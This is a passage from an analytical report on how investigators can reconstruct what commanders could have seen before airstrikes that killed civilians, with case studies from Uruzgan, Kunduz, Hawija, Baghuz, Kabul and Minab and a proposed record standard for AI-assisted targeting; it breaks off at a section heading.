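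According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), drone personnel "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reported that investigators believed the crew had led the commander to think the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The transcript is more exact than either summary, showing that the crew mentioned possible children twice, each time in words that made them easier to discount.

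The records also weaken the claim of urgency. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the Americans first saw them and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters struck. The ground commander thought they could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while one helicopter pilot estimated three hours. At the special forces headquarters in Kandahar, a military lawyer had advised that the grounds for an airstrike were insufficient, and officers had agreed to have the vehicles stopped and searched instead. The commander did not know this, and he had reason to hurry because intercepted radio traffic had convinced him that fighters were surrounding his troops.

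The Americans had plenty of time to look, but the transcripts do not establish that anyone wanted to avoid seeing civilians. The crew openly hoped for a strike, but they also kept the camera on the vehicles and told the analysts to review the report of a child. People who preferred not to know would have had little reason to do either. The crew seem to have decided early that the men were Taliban and then interpreted everything else to fit, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The pilot told investigators that he had made "the safest calls for our guys on the ground".

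A log entry can give the right time but describe the event wrongly. The ground team had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but at 6:01 the helicopter unit logged the request as support for troops in contact with the enemy. Its crews took off believing that the team was already fighting. A reviewer who had only that log would make the same mistake.

Other records had gaps. The headquarters log has no entries for two hours after 5:36, when an inexperienced officer was on watch. Transcripts of the commander's own reports stop at 6:50. He insisted that he told headquarters between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to authorise the attack, while an officer there maintained that headquarters would have stopped it. Participants' memories did not reliably fill the gaps. The sergeant who had read out the messages later claimed that they had all said "possible", and the gunship's commander described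 a reluctance to strike that the transcript does not support.

### What short videos leave out

Few strikes leave as much evidence as the Uruzgan strike. Hathaway and Khan examined more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties. Video was usually the main evidence, but it was often only seconds or minutes long. Sometimes smoke hid the site, or people were out of view inside buildings or under the covers that shade cars and market stalls. The military had recorded the video to see whether the weapon had worked, and no one was routinely assigned to look for civilian harm.

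In one Mosul case from February 2017, an officer first received a few seconds of footage that showed no casualties. After several more attempts, the officer obtained a recording of the blast hitting civilians, and wrote that without it there would have been "insufficient evidence". Standing procedures required units to preserve such material. Some units could not find their footage or would not look for it, but in other cases equipment had failed or no aircraft had filmed the strike.

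Public statements can make the evidence sound better than it is. After strikes on two buildings in Tabqa, Syria, the military announced that it had reviewed the strike video and found insufficient evidence of civilian harm. According to the internal assessment, there was no footage of one building and only two minutes of the other, partly hidden by heat and smoke.

Footage that begins when the bomb lands also leaves out the hour before, which is the period in dispute when investigators look into a missing check.

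Long footage can also mislead a reviewer. The gunship crew that attacked the Kunduz hospital in 2015 had observed it for 68 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*. But the attack took place at about 2 a.m., and the crew's infrared sensors could not show the coloured markings and flag that identified the hospital (Krebs, 2023, *Above the law*). A reviewer who finds an hour of video should therefore ask what a person watching it could have made out.

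### Strike logs and estimates that change

A strike log should show whether a force hit a given place at a given time. When the US military judged an allegation not credible, more than half the time it was because it could find no strike in the area. But Hathaway and Khan found that some logs were badly wrong. One logged position was more than eight kilometres from the building that was hit, on the other side of Mosul. Another was over 100 kilometres from the target described in the military's own file. One officer wrote that a log was "not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes".

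A strike's logged position can be wrong because someone mistyped or misconverted the coordinates, so an error there is poor evidence of concealment. But it can lead a reviewer to the wrong sensor records. For example, a drone that seems to have been available may have been near the logged position but far from the real one.

Worksheets are more revealing, especially if the force keeps every version. In early 2017, the military planned to strike a house in Iraq where it believed Islamic State fighters slept. Shortly before the planned strike, someone saw three children on the roof, and staff sent the file back for review. The next day's worksheet included the children but also reclassified the house as a weapons factory. Because a factory was a more valuable target, this could justify the strike despite the children, without approval from a higher authority. The *New York Times* later found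 that the strike had killed 12 civilians, and found no evidence of an Islamic State target at the site.

The innocent explanation is that new intelligence about the house arrived overnight, in which case the file should contain a dated source for it. Without one, it looks as though the analysts chose the classification to fit the strike. They recorded their reason before the strike but after the children appeared, so a reviewer needs to know when both events happened. A reason first recorded after the strike may still be true, but it deserves less weight than a short note written before it.

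In another Mosul case, analysts had seen civilians entering a building but based the final casualty estimate on a period when none were in view. That could be reasonable if they chose the period to match the planned hour of attack, but it would be hard to defend if they tried several periods and kept the one with the lowest count.

### Warnings that someone set aside

If an officer saw a warning and dismissed it, that is good evidence that the officer knew of a risk, which recklessness requires. However, an officer who has already dismissed 50 false alarms may honestly dismiss the next warning too. The reviewer therefore needs to know how often the system gave warnings and how often they were right.

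The absence of a warning proves little. Before the Kunduz attack, the gunship's systems had not fully loaded the no-strike list, so they could not alert the crew that the target was on it.

People can also override a warning from a colleague. In August 2021, American drones followed a white Toyota around Kabul for eight hours because analysts suspected that it carried a bomb. After the strike was approved, a new report indicated that the attacker would wait until the next day. Those involved disregarded it because they did not want to lose sight of the car, and the strike killed ten civilians. The case is strong evidence against a lack of time, since the report suggested they had another day. But it does not suggest that they were avoiding news of civilians, because losing the car in the city would have been a serious danger if it had held a bomb.

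In Gaza in 2014, drone operators mistook a group of children for Hamas fighters, and an Israeli missile killed one of them. As the others fled, the operators asked by radio where the military compound ended, because they worried about civilians on the public beach. Krebs concludes that the question apparently went unanswered before a second missile killed three more children. The Israeli government cited the exchange as a sign of care, but it is also evidence that the operators knew civilians might be at risk. A precise transcript would show who heard the question and how long they had to answer.

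### Whether AI was involved

In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The chief technology officer of Central Command, which ran the operation, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted responsibility. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with *The Independent*, examined whether AI had caused the error. A military spokesperson said an internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process. The military then added that it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

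Read narrowly, the second answer means only that nobody could match this strike to an official's remarks. It still undermines the first answer, because investigators who cannot tell which strikes used the software cannot rule it out as a cause. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and reports that the military did not examine the technology used to choose targets in them.

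Such records are feasible. The US agency that runs Project Maven, the image-recognition software, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. The notice would also have to appear in the file of any strike that relied on the product.

### A minimum record for AI-assisted targeting

Civilian rules are a starting point, although the European Union's AI Act exempts systems built only for military use. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, checks whether logs identify the system, time, input, output, operator and any risk flags, and whether the provider keeps them for at least six months. Six months is too short for strike records, because Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence almost a year after his death, and the question about AI came even later. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) adds records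 of the model's version and the history of its data, which others would need to reproduce the system's past state.

A minimum record for a targeting system could contain:

- the system's exact version and settings, and any outside model it used
- each input, with the date when someone last verified it
- the proposed target, the confidence level and the harm estimate, as the officer saw them
- every option the system scored but did not recommend, such as a smaller bomb, a later hour or another look
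- the sensors that were free, taken from the tasking log and not from the AI system
- each warning, and who dismissed it, when and why
- who approved the strike, and how long they had the proposal open

The outside model matters because a military product may rely on a commercial model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks developers in a civilian field whether their logs show what each outside component contributed.

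The options that a system did not recommend are the most useful part of its records for distinguishing time pressure from avoidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log rejected plans. Suppose a system considered waiting 20 minutes for a drone and ranked this below an immediate strike. If waiting scored lower because the target might escape, the reason was time. If it scored lower because looking near houses tends to stop strikes, the system had learned to avoid looking. If waiting never appeared as an option, reviewers could discover the omission only from the separate list of free sensors. Scores are also better evidence than a language model's written reasons, which matched its decisions poorly in Tafveez's experiment.

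### Workload, secrecy and false entries

Soldiers under fire cannot fill in forms, but software can capture most of this record automatically. In Uruzgan, the cockpit recording preserved the crew's doubts about the children without any extra work. Where a reason is necessary, a few spoken words would be enough. After a self-defence strike, the officer could explain later, as long as the file shows when they did so.

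These records can reveal what a sensor sees and where it was, which is a better reason to limit who reads them than to avoid making them. The Baghuz reviewers examined classified evidence and published a short summary, so outsiders could not check their conclusion that the commander had acted reasonably. The Department of Defense released the Uruzgan investigation file in May 2011, 15 months after the strike. The ACLU's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011) hosts it in 28 parts. Outside readers could use the file to trace how "children" became "possible children", a detail that the military's press statement leaves out.

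People who expect a review may also tailor their records to the reviewer. *Accountability Capture* (2025) distinguishes records from a system, which describe how it worked, from records about it, some of which describe how it should work. Records from the system are harder to fake. An officer can type "no drone available" before every strike, but a reviewer can check that claim against the tasking log. Identical wording in dozens of files would suggest that officers were entering the phrase routinely.

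Important conversations may also move to channels that leave no transcript. Shortly before the Uruzgan strike, a colonel telephoned the headquarters in Kandahar. He later told investigators that he wanted to minimise collateral damage, but the officer who took the call thought he wanted the vehicles attacked. A list of calls would at least show who intervened and when.

Software can expose tampering with a log by giving each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) tests a system that links batches of AI decision records in this way, but the system has no outside witness, so an insider who controls the keys and the storage could rebuild the whole chain of codes. A force could reduce that risk by sending the latest code every hour to an inspector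 outside the chain of command.

Images and video can carry a signed statement of their origin and edits. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) warns that a simple screen capture removes this statement, and ranks forgery by insiders as the most capable threat. A signature can also be missing for an innocent reason. In Uruzgan, the drone crew discussed removing the metadata from a still image of the people at the vehicles, apparently to give others a clear picture.

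A valid signature or an unbroken chain shows that nobody changed an entry after it was made. The entry may still have been false when it was written, and the log may omit other events. To find such problems, a reviewer has to compare records that different people and machines made independently, such as an officer's note that no drone was nearby and the flight tracks of every drone in the area.

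## Reconstructing what could have been seen before a strike

The records of a strike show what people looked at. To judge whether they had time to look further, a reviewer also needs to know what else they could have looked at and how long that would have taken. A counterfactual review reconstructs this from the sensors, databases and other sources that existed at the time.

### The steps of a counterfactual review

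A reviewer can work through five steps:

1. Fix the deadline, meaning the last moment at which the attacker could have struck without losing the target or leaving people exposed to it.
2. List every source that might have helped, including aircraft, satellites, no-strike lists, old imagery, informants, allied forces and other agencies.
3. Establish which of these were free, which were in range, and which the person deciding knew about.
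4. Estimate how long each look would have taken, and how likely it was to reveal civilians.
5. Compare that delay with the time left before the deadline, and with the urgency the attacker claimed.

The deadline is often later than the moment the bomb fell, and reviewers have to estimate it from what people knew at the time. Suppose a launcher's crew needed 30 minutes to pack up, and a drone was 40 kilometres away. Requesting the drone would have taken three minutes, flying it there eight, and getting a useful look at the house next door ten. The total is 21 minutes, so there would have been time to look, but not if the crew had needed only 15 minutes to pack up.

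If the officer did not know that a source existed, the reviewer can learn little about the officer's motives from the failure to check it. The reviewer may learn a good deal about headquarters, which is responsible for the intelligence system. The reviewer should therefore record separately what the officer could have seen and what the force could have seen.

The fourth step needs the most judgment. A drone might have flown over for an hour and shown only a roof. Even a clear view of civilians would not have changed the estimate if the attacker's rules excluded those civilians from it.

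If there was no time to look before the deadline, the claim of time pressure stands. If there was easily enough time, the claim fails, but carelessness, a mistaken belief and strategic avoidance all remain possible explanations. The method is much better at ruling out a lack of time than at identifying the actual reason for not looking.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows that it happened. The legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski demonstrated it in 1995 with a question much like a strike reviewer's. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a drawbridge operator in winter to reduce the risk of a flood, and 24 percent said it should. They told other participants that the city had not paid for one and that a flood had followed, and 57 percent of these judged the city negligent. Instructing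 another group to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

Telling reviewers to be fair is therefore not enough, and withholding the outcome from them is a better safeguard. Someone outside the review removes everything added to the file after the decision to strike. Before learning what happened, the reviewers write down how likely they think it is that civilians are present and whether they would look again.

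Cutting off the file does not remove all the hindsight. If the person preparing it keeps only the three messages that turned out to matter, the warning will look far more obvious than it did among 200 other messages, so the reviewers should get the whole hour of chat. They will also guess that a strike under review went badly, so the force should mix in files from strikes that harmed nobody. For a famous strike the method may fail altogether, because the reviewers will recognise it.

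Video needs a separate test. Suppose that after watching the footage many times, investigators find a child in its last minutes. They could show those minutes once, at normal speed, to 20 analysts who do not know the case, along with clips that contain no child. If 18 notice the child and few report one in the other clips, the crew should probably have noticed too. If only three notice the child, a second analyst watching that night would probably have missed the child as well.

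### The fuel tankers at Kunduz, 2009

On 3 September 2009 insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which then got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base at Kunduz. The insurgents brought in villagers to drain some of the fuel. That night the base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein, ordered American jets to bomb the tankers. The times below come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021).

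| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8 p.m. | An informant tells the base about the hijacking |
| 9.55 p.m. | An aircraft on another task receives orders to find the tankers |
| 12.15 a.m. | The aircraft finds them and films vehicles and many people |
| 12.30 a.m. | The informant reports armed insurgents and no civilians |
| 12.48 a.m. | The aircraft leaves, short of fuel |
| About 1 a.m. | Klein declares "troops in contact" |
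| 1.10 a.m. | Two F-15 jets arrive |
| 1.49 a.m. | The jets drop two 500-pound bombs |

Nobody has established how many people died. An Afghan government commission counted 69 insurgents and 30 civilians, while UN investigators counted 74 civilians, many of them children. Abdul Hanan, who brought the case, lost two sons aged twelve and eight.

Klein's staff had asked for a replacement aircraft, and headquarters had answered that it could send one only if there were "troops in contact," meaning soldiers fighting the enemy. There were none. Marchant writes in *Insufficient Knowledge in Kunduz* that Klein considered the fighters and tankers an imminent threat because they were so close to his base. He had reason to be afraid, since insurgents had been attacking his troops for months and intelligence had warned of an assault on the base with vehicles full of explosives.

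The declaration was a false report made to obtain a sensor. It brought aircraft back over the sandbank, which an officer who wanted to avoid seeing civilians would have had little reason to arrange. But it also misled the pilots, which weakened the last independent check on the strike. In the cockpit transcript that Marchant quotes, one pilot told the other that something did not feel right. They went ahead partly because the German air controller had spoken of an imminent threat and might know more than they did.

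The tankers could not move, so the deadline was when the insurgents might free them. Nobody knew when that would be, but the jets' crews could have seen the tankers start to move. A reviewer would need the jets' fuel records to work out how long Klein could have kept watching.

Watching longer from the air might not have shown who was there. The infrared pictures did not show whether people were carrying weapons, and Taliban fighters dressed like civilians. A ground patrol could have got a closer look, but at considerable risk. When a German team went to the site the next day, the drive took 21 minutes, and the team came under fire even though about 100 Afghan security personnel were protecting it. Protecting troops is a good reason not to have sent a patrol at night.

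The pilots offered to fly low over the tankers to scatter the people around them, but Klein refused. The pass would have taken minutes and left the tankers where they were. However, it would have given up the chance to kill the fighters, which German prosecutors accepted as one of the strike's two legitimate aims. The refusal is therefore much better explained by a choice about the target than by a lack of time.

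Klein's belief that only insurgents were present depended heavily on one informant. His staff called the informant at least seven times through an interpreter and always got the same answer. Repeated calls can detect a change at the site, but they don't help if the source is lying or can't see it. If there was a one-in-five chance before the first call that the informant was lying or couldn't see the site, seven consistent answers would leave that chance about the same. Hanan's lawyers alleged that the informant was not at the sandbank, though a German court found that they had offered no suitable evidence.

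Other clues were available without a new sensor. Staff in the command post had counted around 70 people, and the lawyers argued that insurgents there normally moved in groups of ten or fewer. Marchant also cites a press report that Klein knew one of the hijacked drivers was still alive, in which case at least one person at the site was probably a civilian.

German federal prosecutors closed the criminal case in April 2010. They found it credible that Klein expected no civilians at nearly two in the morning, during Ramadan, at least 850 metres from the nearest village. The informant had been reliable a few days earlier, and his account matched the video. They also concluded that no further reconnaissance had been possible in time. This conclusion is the weakest part of their reasoning, because it does not explain why the strike had to come at 1.49 and not half an hour later. Ramadan is ambiguous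 evidence, since Hanan's lawyers argued that many villagers were awake and outdoors because of it.

A parliamentary inquiry was more critical, concluding in 2011 that Klein had partly violated the rules of engagement and that, given what the inquiry knew, the strike was disproportionate and should not have happened. It added that he had acted to the best of his knowledge to protect his soldiers. The two findings differ partly because the inquiry had information that Klein lacked. But the rules of engagement were in force that night, so hindsight does not explain the finding that he partly violated them.

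In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim for compensation. It accepted that Klein could not have foreseen that civilians were present and had taken all feasible precautions. The European judges then ruled unanimously that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to their court's press release, reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). Their ruling concerned only whether Germany had investigated the deaths properly, though people sometimes cite it as approval of the strike.

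*Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) found the ruling on the investigation unconvincing. Meloni, who advised Hanan in the case, writes in *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* that the ruling disappointed many because it brought the victims no justice. The sharpest criticism of the strike itself came from a secret NATO report, leaked to the German press, which described reliance on a single human source as inadequate for such a complex target. Marchant warns that a few leaked sentences may mislead without their context, but agrees that the duty to gather intelligence continues until the attack.

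The evidence favours a sincere error by Klein over strategic avoidance. He brought aircraft back, questioned the informant repeatedly, and chose smaller bombs than the pilots recommended. However, he kept asking the same source and turned down an option that could have saved lives. Although the threat to the base was real, he largely created the urgency at 1.49 himself.

### The car-bomb factory at Hawija, 2015

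On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, as part of an American-led coalition. Explosives stored inside went off and devastated the surrounding industrial zone. At least 70 civilians died, and the peace organisation PAX puts the figure at 85 or more in its *Committee Sorgdrager*.

Lack of time is a poor explanation here. U.S. Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015) shows that the American commander approved the target on 29 May, three hours after a board had validated it, and asked for an expedited strike. The jets attacked four days later. Individual car bombs could have left the factory in the meantime, which was a reason for some haste, but the factory itself was a fixed target. The Dutch also moved the attack from 9 p.m. to midnight to spare civilians, so the strike could be delayed by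 at least three hours.

The reviewer then has to separate two things the planners did not know: that people were living in the industrial zone, and how much explosive was in the factory.

A longer look might well have revealed the residents. A Dutch commission of inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), considered it very plausible that displaced families were sheltering near the target. A local businessman had lent them a building. Some worked as night guards, so the zone was unlikely to be empty at midnight. The Dutch had approved the strike after the Americans advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

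The commission could not establish how long anyone had watched the site. But it found a file from six weeks later that recorded 23 hours of drone video of another car-bomb factory. Surveillance on that scale was therefore possible in the campaign, although American officers told the commission that drones were scarce and went mainly to high-value targets. Four days would have been enough time for that much surveillance if a drone was free.

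The explosives were much harder to find. An Iraqi who had gathered intelligence in the town said that one tanker truck had arrived about a day and a half before the attack, and that he had reported it. He did not know what was in it, and another former informant doubted that any observer could have told. The man who reported the tanker also said that no displaced people lived in the zone, but several property owners contradicted him. A reviewer who accepted his tanker report without noticing this contradiction would be choosing the evidence that fits the outcome.

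Seeing the residents might not have changed the decision either. The American method for estimating collateral damage leaves out secondary explosions because nobody can predict them consistently, and commanders are only told to bear the risk in mind. According to documents obtained by The Intercept (2022), planners expected the bombs to affect one civilian structure, a shed. The nearest residential area was about 150 metres away, and the shock wave travelled more than 230 metres. But the area was outside the predicted damage, so the estimate would have left out its residents even if drone footage had shown them clearly.

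The American investigating officer found the strike lawful and the explosion exceptional. The officer compared it with attacks on 13 other bomb factories, none of which had caused comparable damage. This comparison is relevant, but the planners could not have relied on the attacks that came after Hawija, and the sample is small. If one such attack in ten ended in disaster, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no disasters in 13 attacks. American officers told the commission that long experience in Iraq and Afghanistan also suggested such explosions were exceptional. The commission found that the Dutch had never systematically analysed their own earlier strikes.

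The Dutch defence minister had told parliament that experts assessed the risk of secondary explosions beforehand, using an estimate of the explosives on site. The commission found no trace of such an estimate from before the attack. The two Dutch officers who might have been the experts said they had made no such assessment.

Those officers held the "red card", the power to refuse a strike on behalf of the Netherlands, but they had little information to help them decide when to use it. The CIA had confirmed the target from four human sources and noted the risk to the neighbourhood next door, but it shared that remark only within a group of five English-speaking allies. The commission did not think anyone had deliberately hidden it from the Dutch, since coalitions routinely restrict intelligence in this way. Commentators in Just Security stress the commission's finding that the Dutch had no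 intelligence of their own and no means to verify what the Americans told them.

The Dutch military had known for months that its staff could not see the data behind American targets. An addendum by the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), based on newly released documents, describes how Dutch military intelligence warned the chief of defence about this in October 2014. That same month, a Dutch officer in Qatar wrote that he had to trust a collateral damage estimate he was not allowed to read. The Americans had asked the Netherlands to place an intelligence officer and a lawyer in the operations centre, as Denmark had done, but the Netherlands had placed neither.

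The documents suggest that the government had ordinary reasons for not building a stronger intelligence position, though the decision could look like a preference not to know. A stronger position would have required dozens of extra staff, several million euros and up to a year. The government had already told parliament how many people it would send, and other missions would have lost analysts. No document in the addendum suggests that anyone feared what the analysts would find. The commission still called the arrangement a deliberate risk.

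It reached a similar conclusion about the American commander, who knew that the intelligence was limited and that homes were nearby, and went ahead because car bombs were killing so many people. Both forces should have known that people lived and worked in the zone. The American chief of targets had written that nobody could have predicted the explosion. NL Times reported that the Dutch state's lawyers similarly argued in court that the coalition almost never knew how much explosive a factory held. But if the amount was almost always unknown, planners should have treated that uncertainty as a standing risk near homes.

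In January 2026 the Dutch defence minister apologised in Iraq for an error based on inaccurate intelligence, according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026). The ministry still maintains that the strike was legal.

The ministry also told the commission that video from a flight over Hawija the next morning no longer existed. The video turned up at a Dutch air base in March 2025 and showed damage well into the residential areas. The commission concluded that officials had obstructed its work. This is serious evidence about how the ministry handled the aftermath, but it reveals little about the days before the strike, because people who made an honest mistake may also hide the result.

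The Hawija strike combined an intelligence error with a risk that commanders knowingly accepted. It was closer to recklessness than to strategic avoidance, since there is no sign that anyone declined to look because of what they might find.

### The crowd at Baghuz, 2019

When the American special operations commander called in a jet to defend allied fighters at Baghuz, Syria, on 18 March 2019, an aircraft with a better view was already overhead. This raises the question of what the commander would have seen with that view.

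According to a 2021 *New York Times* investigation, an officer in the commander's task force checked the area on standard-definition drone video and saw no civilians. Another drone was sending high-definition video of the same ground to the air operations centre in Qatar, and that video showed the crowd of women and children, with two or three armed men nearby.

The better drone was in range and already filming the right place, so using it would have taken no flying time. But it fails the third step because, according to the US military, the task force did not know the drone was there. Officers told the newspaper that the task force was so secretive that the staff in Qatar did not know a strike was coming.

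How long a second look would have taken depends on whether the two groups had a working channel. If they did, somebody could have asked Qatar for another view in a minute or two, which would probably have been quick enough even in a real emergency, since the officer had time to check one drone's video. Otherwise, the request might have gone through several headquarters while the allied fighters remained under fire.

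There was another chance to look after the first bomb. The newspaper reported that survivors were visible on the high-definition video before the next bombs fell. The duty to suspend an attack applies between bombs, but it could help only if someone who could see the crowd could contact someone who could stop the jet.

The Army's 2022 review did not blame the commander for relying on inaccurate data and found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement. The reviewers counted 52 fighters and four civilians among the dead. The military had earlier acknowledged about 80 deaths and said it could not tell whether 60 of those people were civilians.

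Critics had raised objections long before the review. An Air Force lawyer in Qatar told investigators soon after the strike that it might be a war crime, and a civilian evaluator in the Pentagon inspector general's office later complained that his superiors had stalled the case. Both objected partly to units labelling strikes as self-defence, which let them bypass the usual checks. Their complaints justify doubting the official claim that the strike was urgent, but do not show that the allied fighters were safe.

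The public evidence suggests that the commander made an error under pressure that may have been real. It is less favourable to the force, because someone had chosen to keep the task force separate from the people watching the battlefield, and a mistake of this kind was a foreseeable result. A reviewer would need evidence that this choice was meant to keep unwelcome information away from the task force before calling it strategic avoidance. Protecting secret operations is another plausible reason for the separation.

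### The white Toyota in Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American drones followed a white Toyota around the city. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. An American missile struck the car in a family's courtyard and killed ten people, seven of them children.

The reasons to fear an attack were better documented than for most strikes. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Intelligence pointed to another attack, possibly with a white Toyota, a very common car in Kabul. Analysts read Ahmadi's ordinary errands as preparations for that attack. The containers he and his colleagues loaded into the car probably held water.

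The eight hours of surveillance allowed time for many checks, but the strike cell used most of it to track the car. The deadline was when a car bomb could reach the airport, a few kilometres away. When Ahmadi parked in the courtyard, the crew saw a chance to strike away from crowded streets, and they did not know how long he would stay. The late report of an attack planned for the next day suggested they had more time, but they could not fully rely on it.

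The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. He stressed that the child was easy to miss and that he had found the evidence by looking for it, knowing what had happened. This fairly describes hindsight bias, but Said also knew the outcome when he judged that the child was not obvious. The analysts' test would be a good way to check for hindsight bias.

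Two minutes would have been enough to stop the launch if someone was watching for people and not only for the car. According to CNN, the CIA warned that civilians, possibly including children, were at the site, but the warning came seconds before the missile hit. If another agency was watching the courtyard, the reviewer needs to know when it first saw people there and how it passed on its warning. A direct line from that agency to the strike cell might have helped more than another drone.

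Said concluded that the strike broke no law and resulted from confirmation bias and failures of communication. He recommended that strike cells include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. The Pentagon punished nobody. Steven Kwon, who ran the aid group, asked how such a mistake could have happened if no one had acted wrongly. Said found that the crew were sincere, but an honest mistake can still be unreasonable, and his finding does not settle whether eight hours of surveillance should have produced a better identification.

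The evidence strongly favours a mistake rather than a choice not to look. The crew feared an attack, and nothing public suggests that they turned a camera away or refused to look because they might see civilians. They were under pressure, but that does not explain the mistake, which began hours before the launch, when analysts settled on the wrong car.

### Motive and secret sensors

A reconstruction can show that a look was possible without showing why nobody took it. The Kunduz record shows that Klein was offered a low pass and refused it. That record would be the same whether he wanted to kill the fighters, feared losing control of the tankers, or suspected that the people who scattered would turn out to be villagers. The prosecutors relied on his account, on witnesses from the command post, and on how carefully he had acted before. These are reasonable sources, but the witnesses were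 his subordinates, and one of them was a suspect.

Before the Hawija strike, the person who drew up the damage estimate, the commander who accepted the risk and the Dutch officers who did not refuse it each had different information. A reviewer can say what the coalition could have known, but cannot explain why it did not know by examining one person's motive.

The list of sources in the second step is also incomplete whenever a state keeps a sensor secret. *Know Your Enemy* (Marchant, 2019) quotes the ICRC's observation that the facts known to a commander are rarely made public. The public report on the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz ran to 126 pages, while the classified evidence reportedly exceeded 3,000. Allied governments face the same problem. When the Dutch defence ministry received the American investigation of Hawija in January 2016, the CIA's remark about the neighbourhood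 was blacked out. The ministry first read the remark in the version released under the American freedom of information law.

A reviewer who doesn't know that a secret satellite had a clear view of the site will wrongly accept that nobody could have looked, and one who doesn't know that a secret intercept showed the target was about to leave will wrongly dismiss the urgency. An inspector with full clearance could help by reporting, for each strike, whether any undisclosed source had a view of the site and whether the commander could have used it in time. Even those answers might reveal what a sensor can do, and outsiders would have to trust the inspector.

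## The school strike in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In many disputed strikes the target was a vehicle or a group of people who might have left, but here it was a building that had been a school for about ten years.

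### The site and the strike

The school opened in 2016 beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall separated the two. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, UN investigators listed several features that identified the building before the strike, including children's murals on the outer walls, school signs and playground areas. A satellite looking straight down would miss the murals but could see a playground. Google Earth showed a play area there as early as 2017, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports, and a wall went up around a nearby clinic between 2022 and 2024. Anyone who compared old and new images of the base could have noticed both changes.

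Saturday, 28 February, was the start of the Iranian working week. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m. Between 170 and 264 pupils were at school, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to an article in Just Security. The building would probably have been empty at night or on a Friday, but planners who thought it was part of the base had no reason to choose those hours to avoid harming children.

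The UN investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, and found that two munitions had hit the school a short time apart. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the first struck the lower floor and the second the upper floor, where children had moved. Some accounts give three hits on the school. Early readings of satellite images had found only one, but two missiles that land in nearly the same place can be hard to tell apart from above.

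Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, an American long-range cruise missile. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the military was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. President Donald Trump suggested in March that Iran might have been responsible because "other nations have Tomahawks", according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). None of the other nations that have Tomahawks was fighting in this war. Also in March, a preliminary American military inquiry concluded that US forces were probably responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data.

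### The death tolls

Nobody has published a final count. The available figures come mostly from Iranian officials and state media, and they don't all cover the same people.

In March, KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited state media for a total of 182, made up of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. However, Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which draws on the Associated Press, reports that state media gave 168 as the total for everyone. One of the two accounts may have confused the total with the number of children. According to The Journal's *UN mission says 'grounds to believe' US committed war crime*, Iran later listed 120 schoolchildren, 26 educators, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby pharmacy, which adds up to 155.

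| Total | Children | Whose figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 | At least 168 | Iranian state media, March | KSL |
| 168 | Most of the dead | Iranian state media | Gulf News |
| At least 165 | Not separated | An article from March | Just Security |
| 155 | 120 | Iran's later breakdown | The Journal |
| At least 156 | Most of the dead | UN investigators | YAC News |

Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* counts 123 children under 13 among more than 160 dead. The best check on all these totals is a list of individuals. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes one that the research group compiled from public sources, with names and ages, and that the Associated Press used in a reconstruction five months after the strike.

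The differences between the figures hardly affect the question of why nobody checked. Even if the lowest figure is correct, anyone who looked at the building during school hours would probably have seen many civilians.

### What the target record missed

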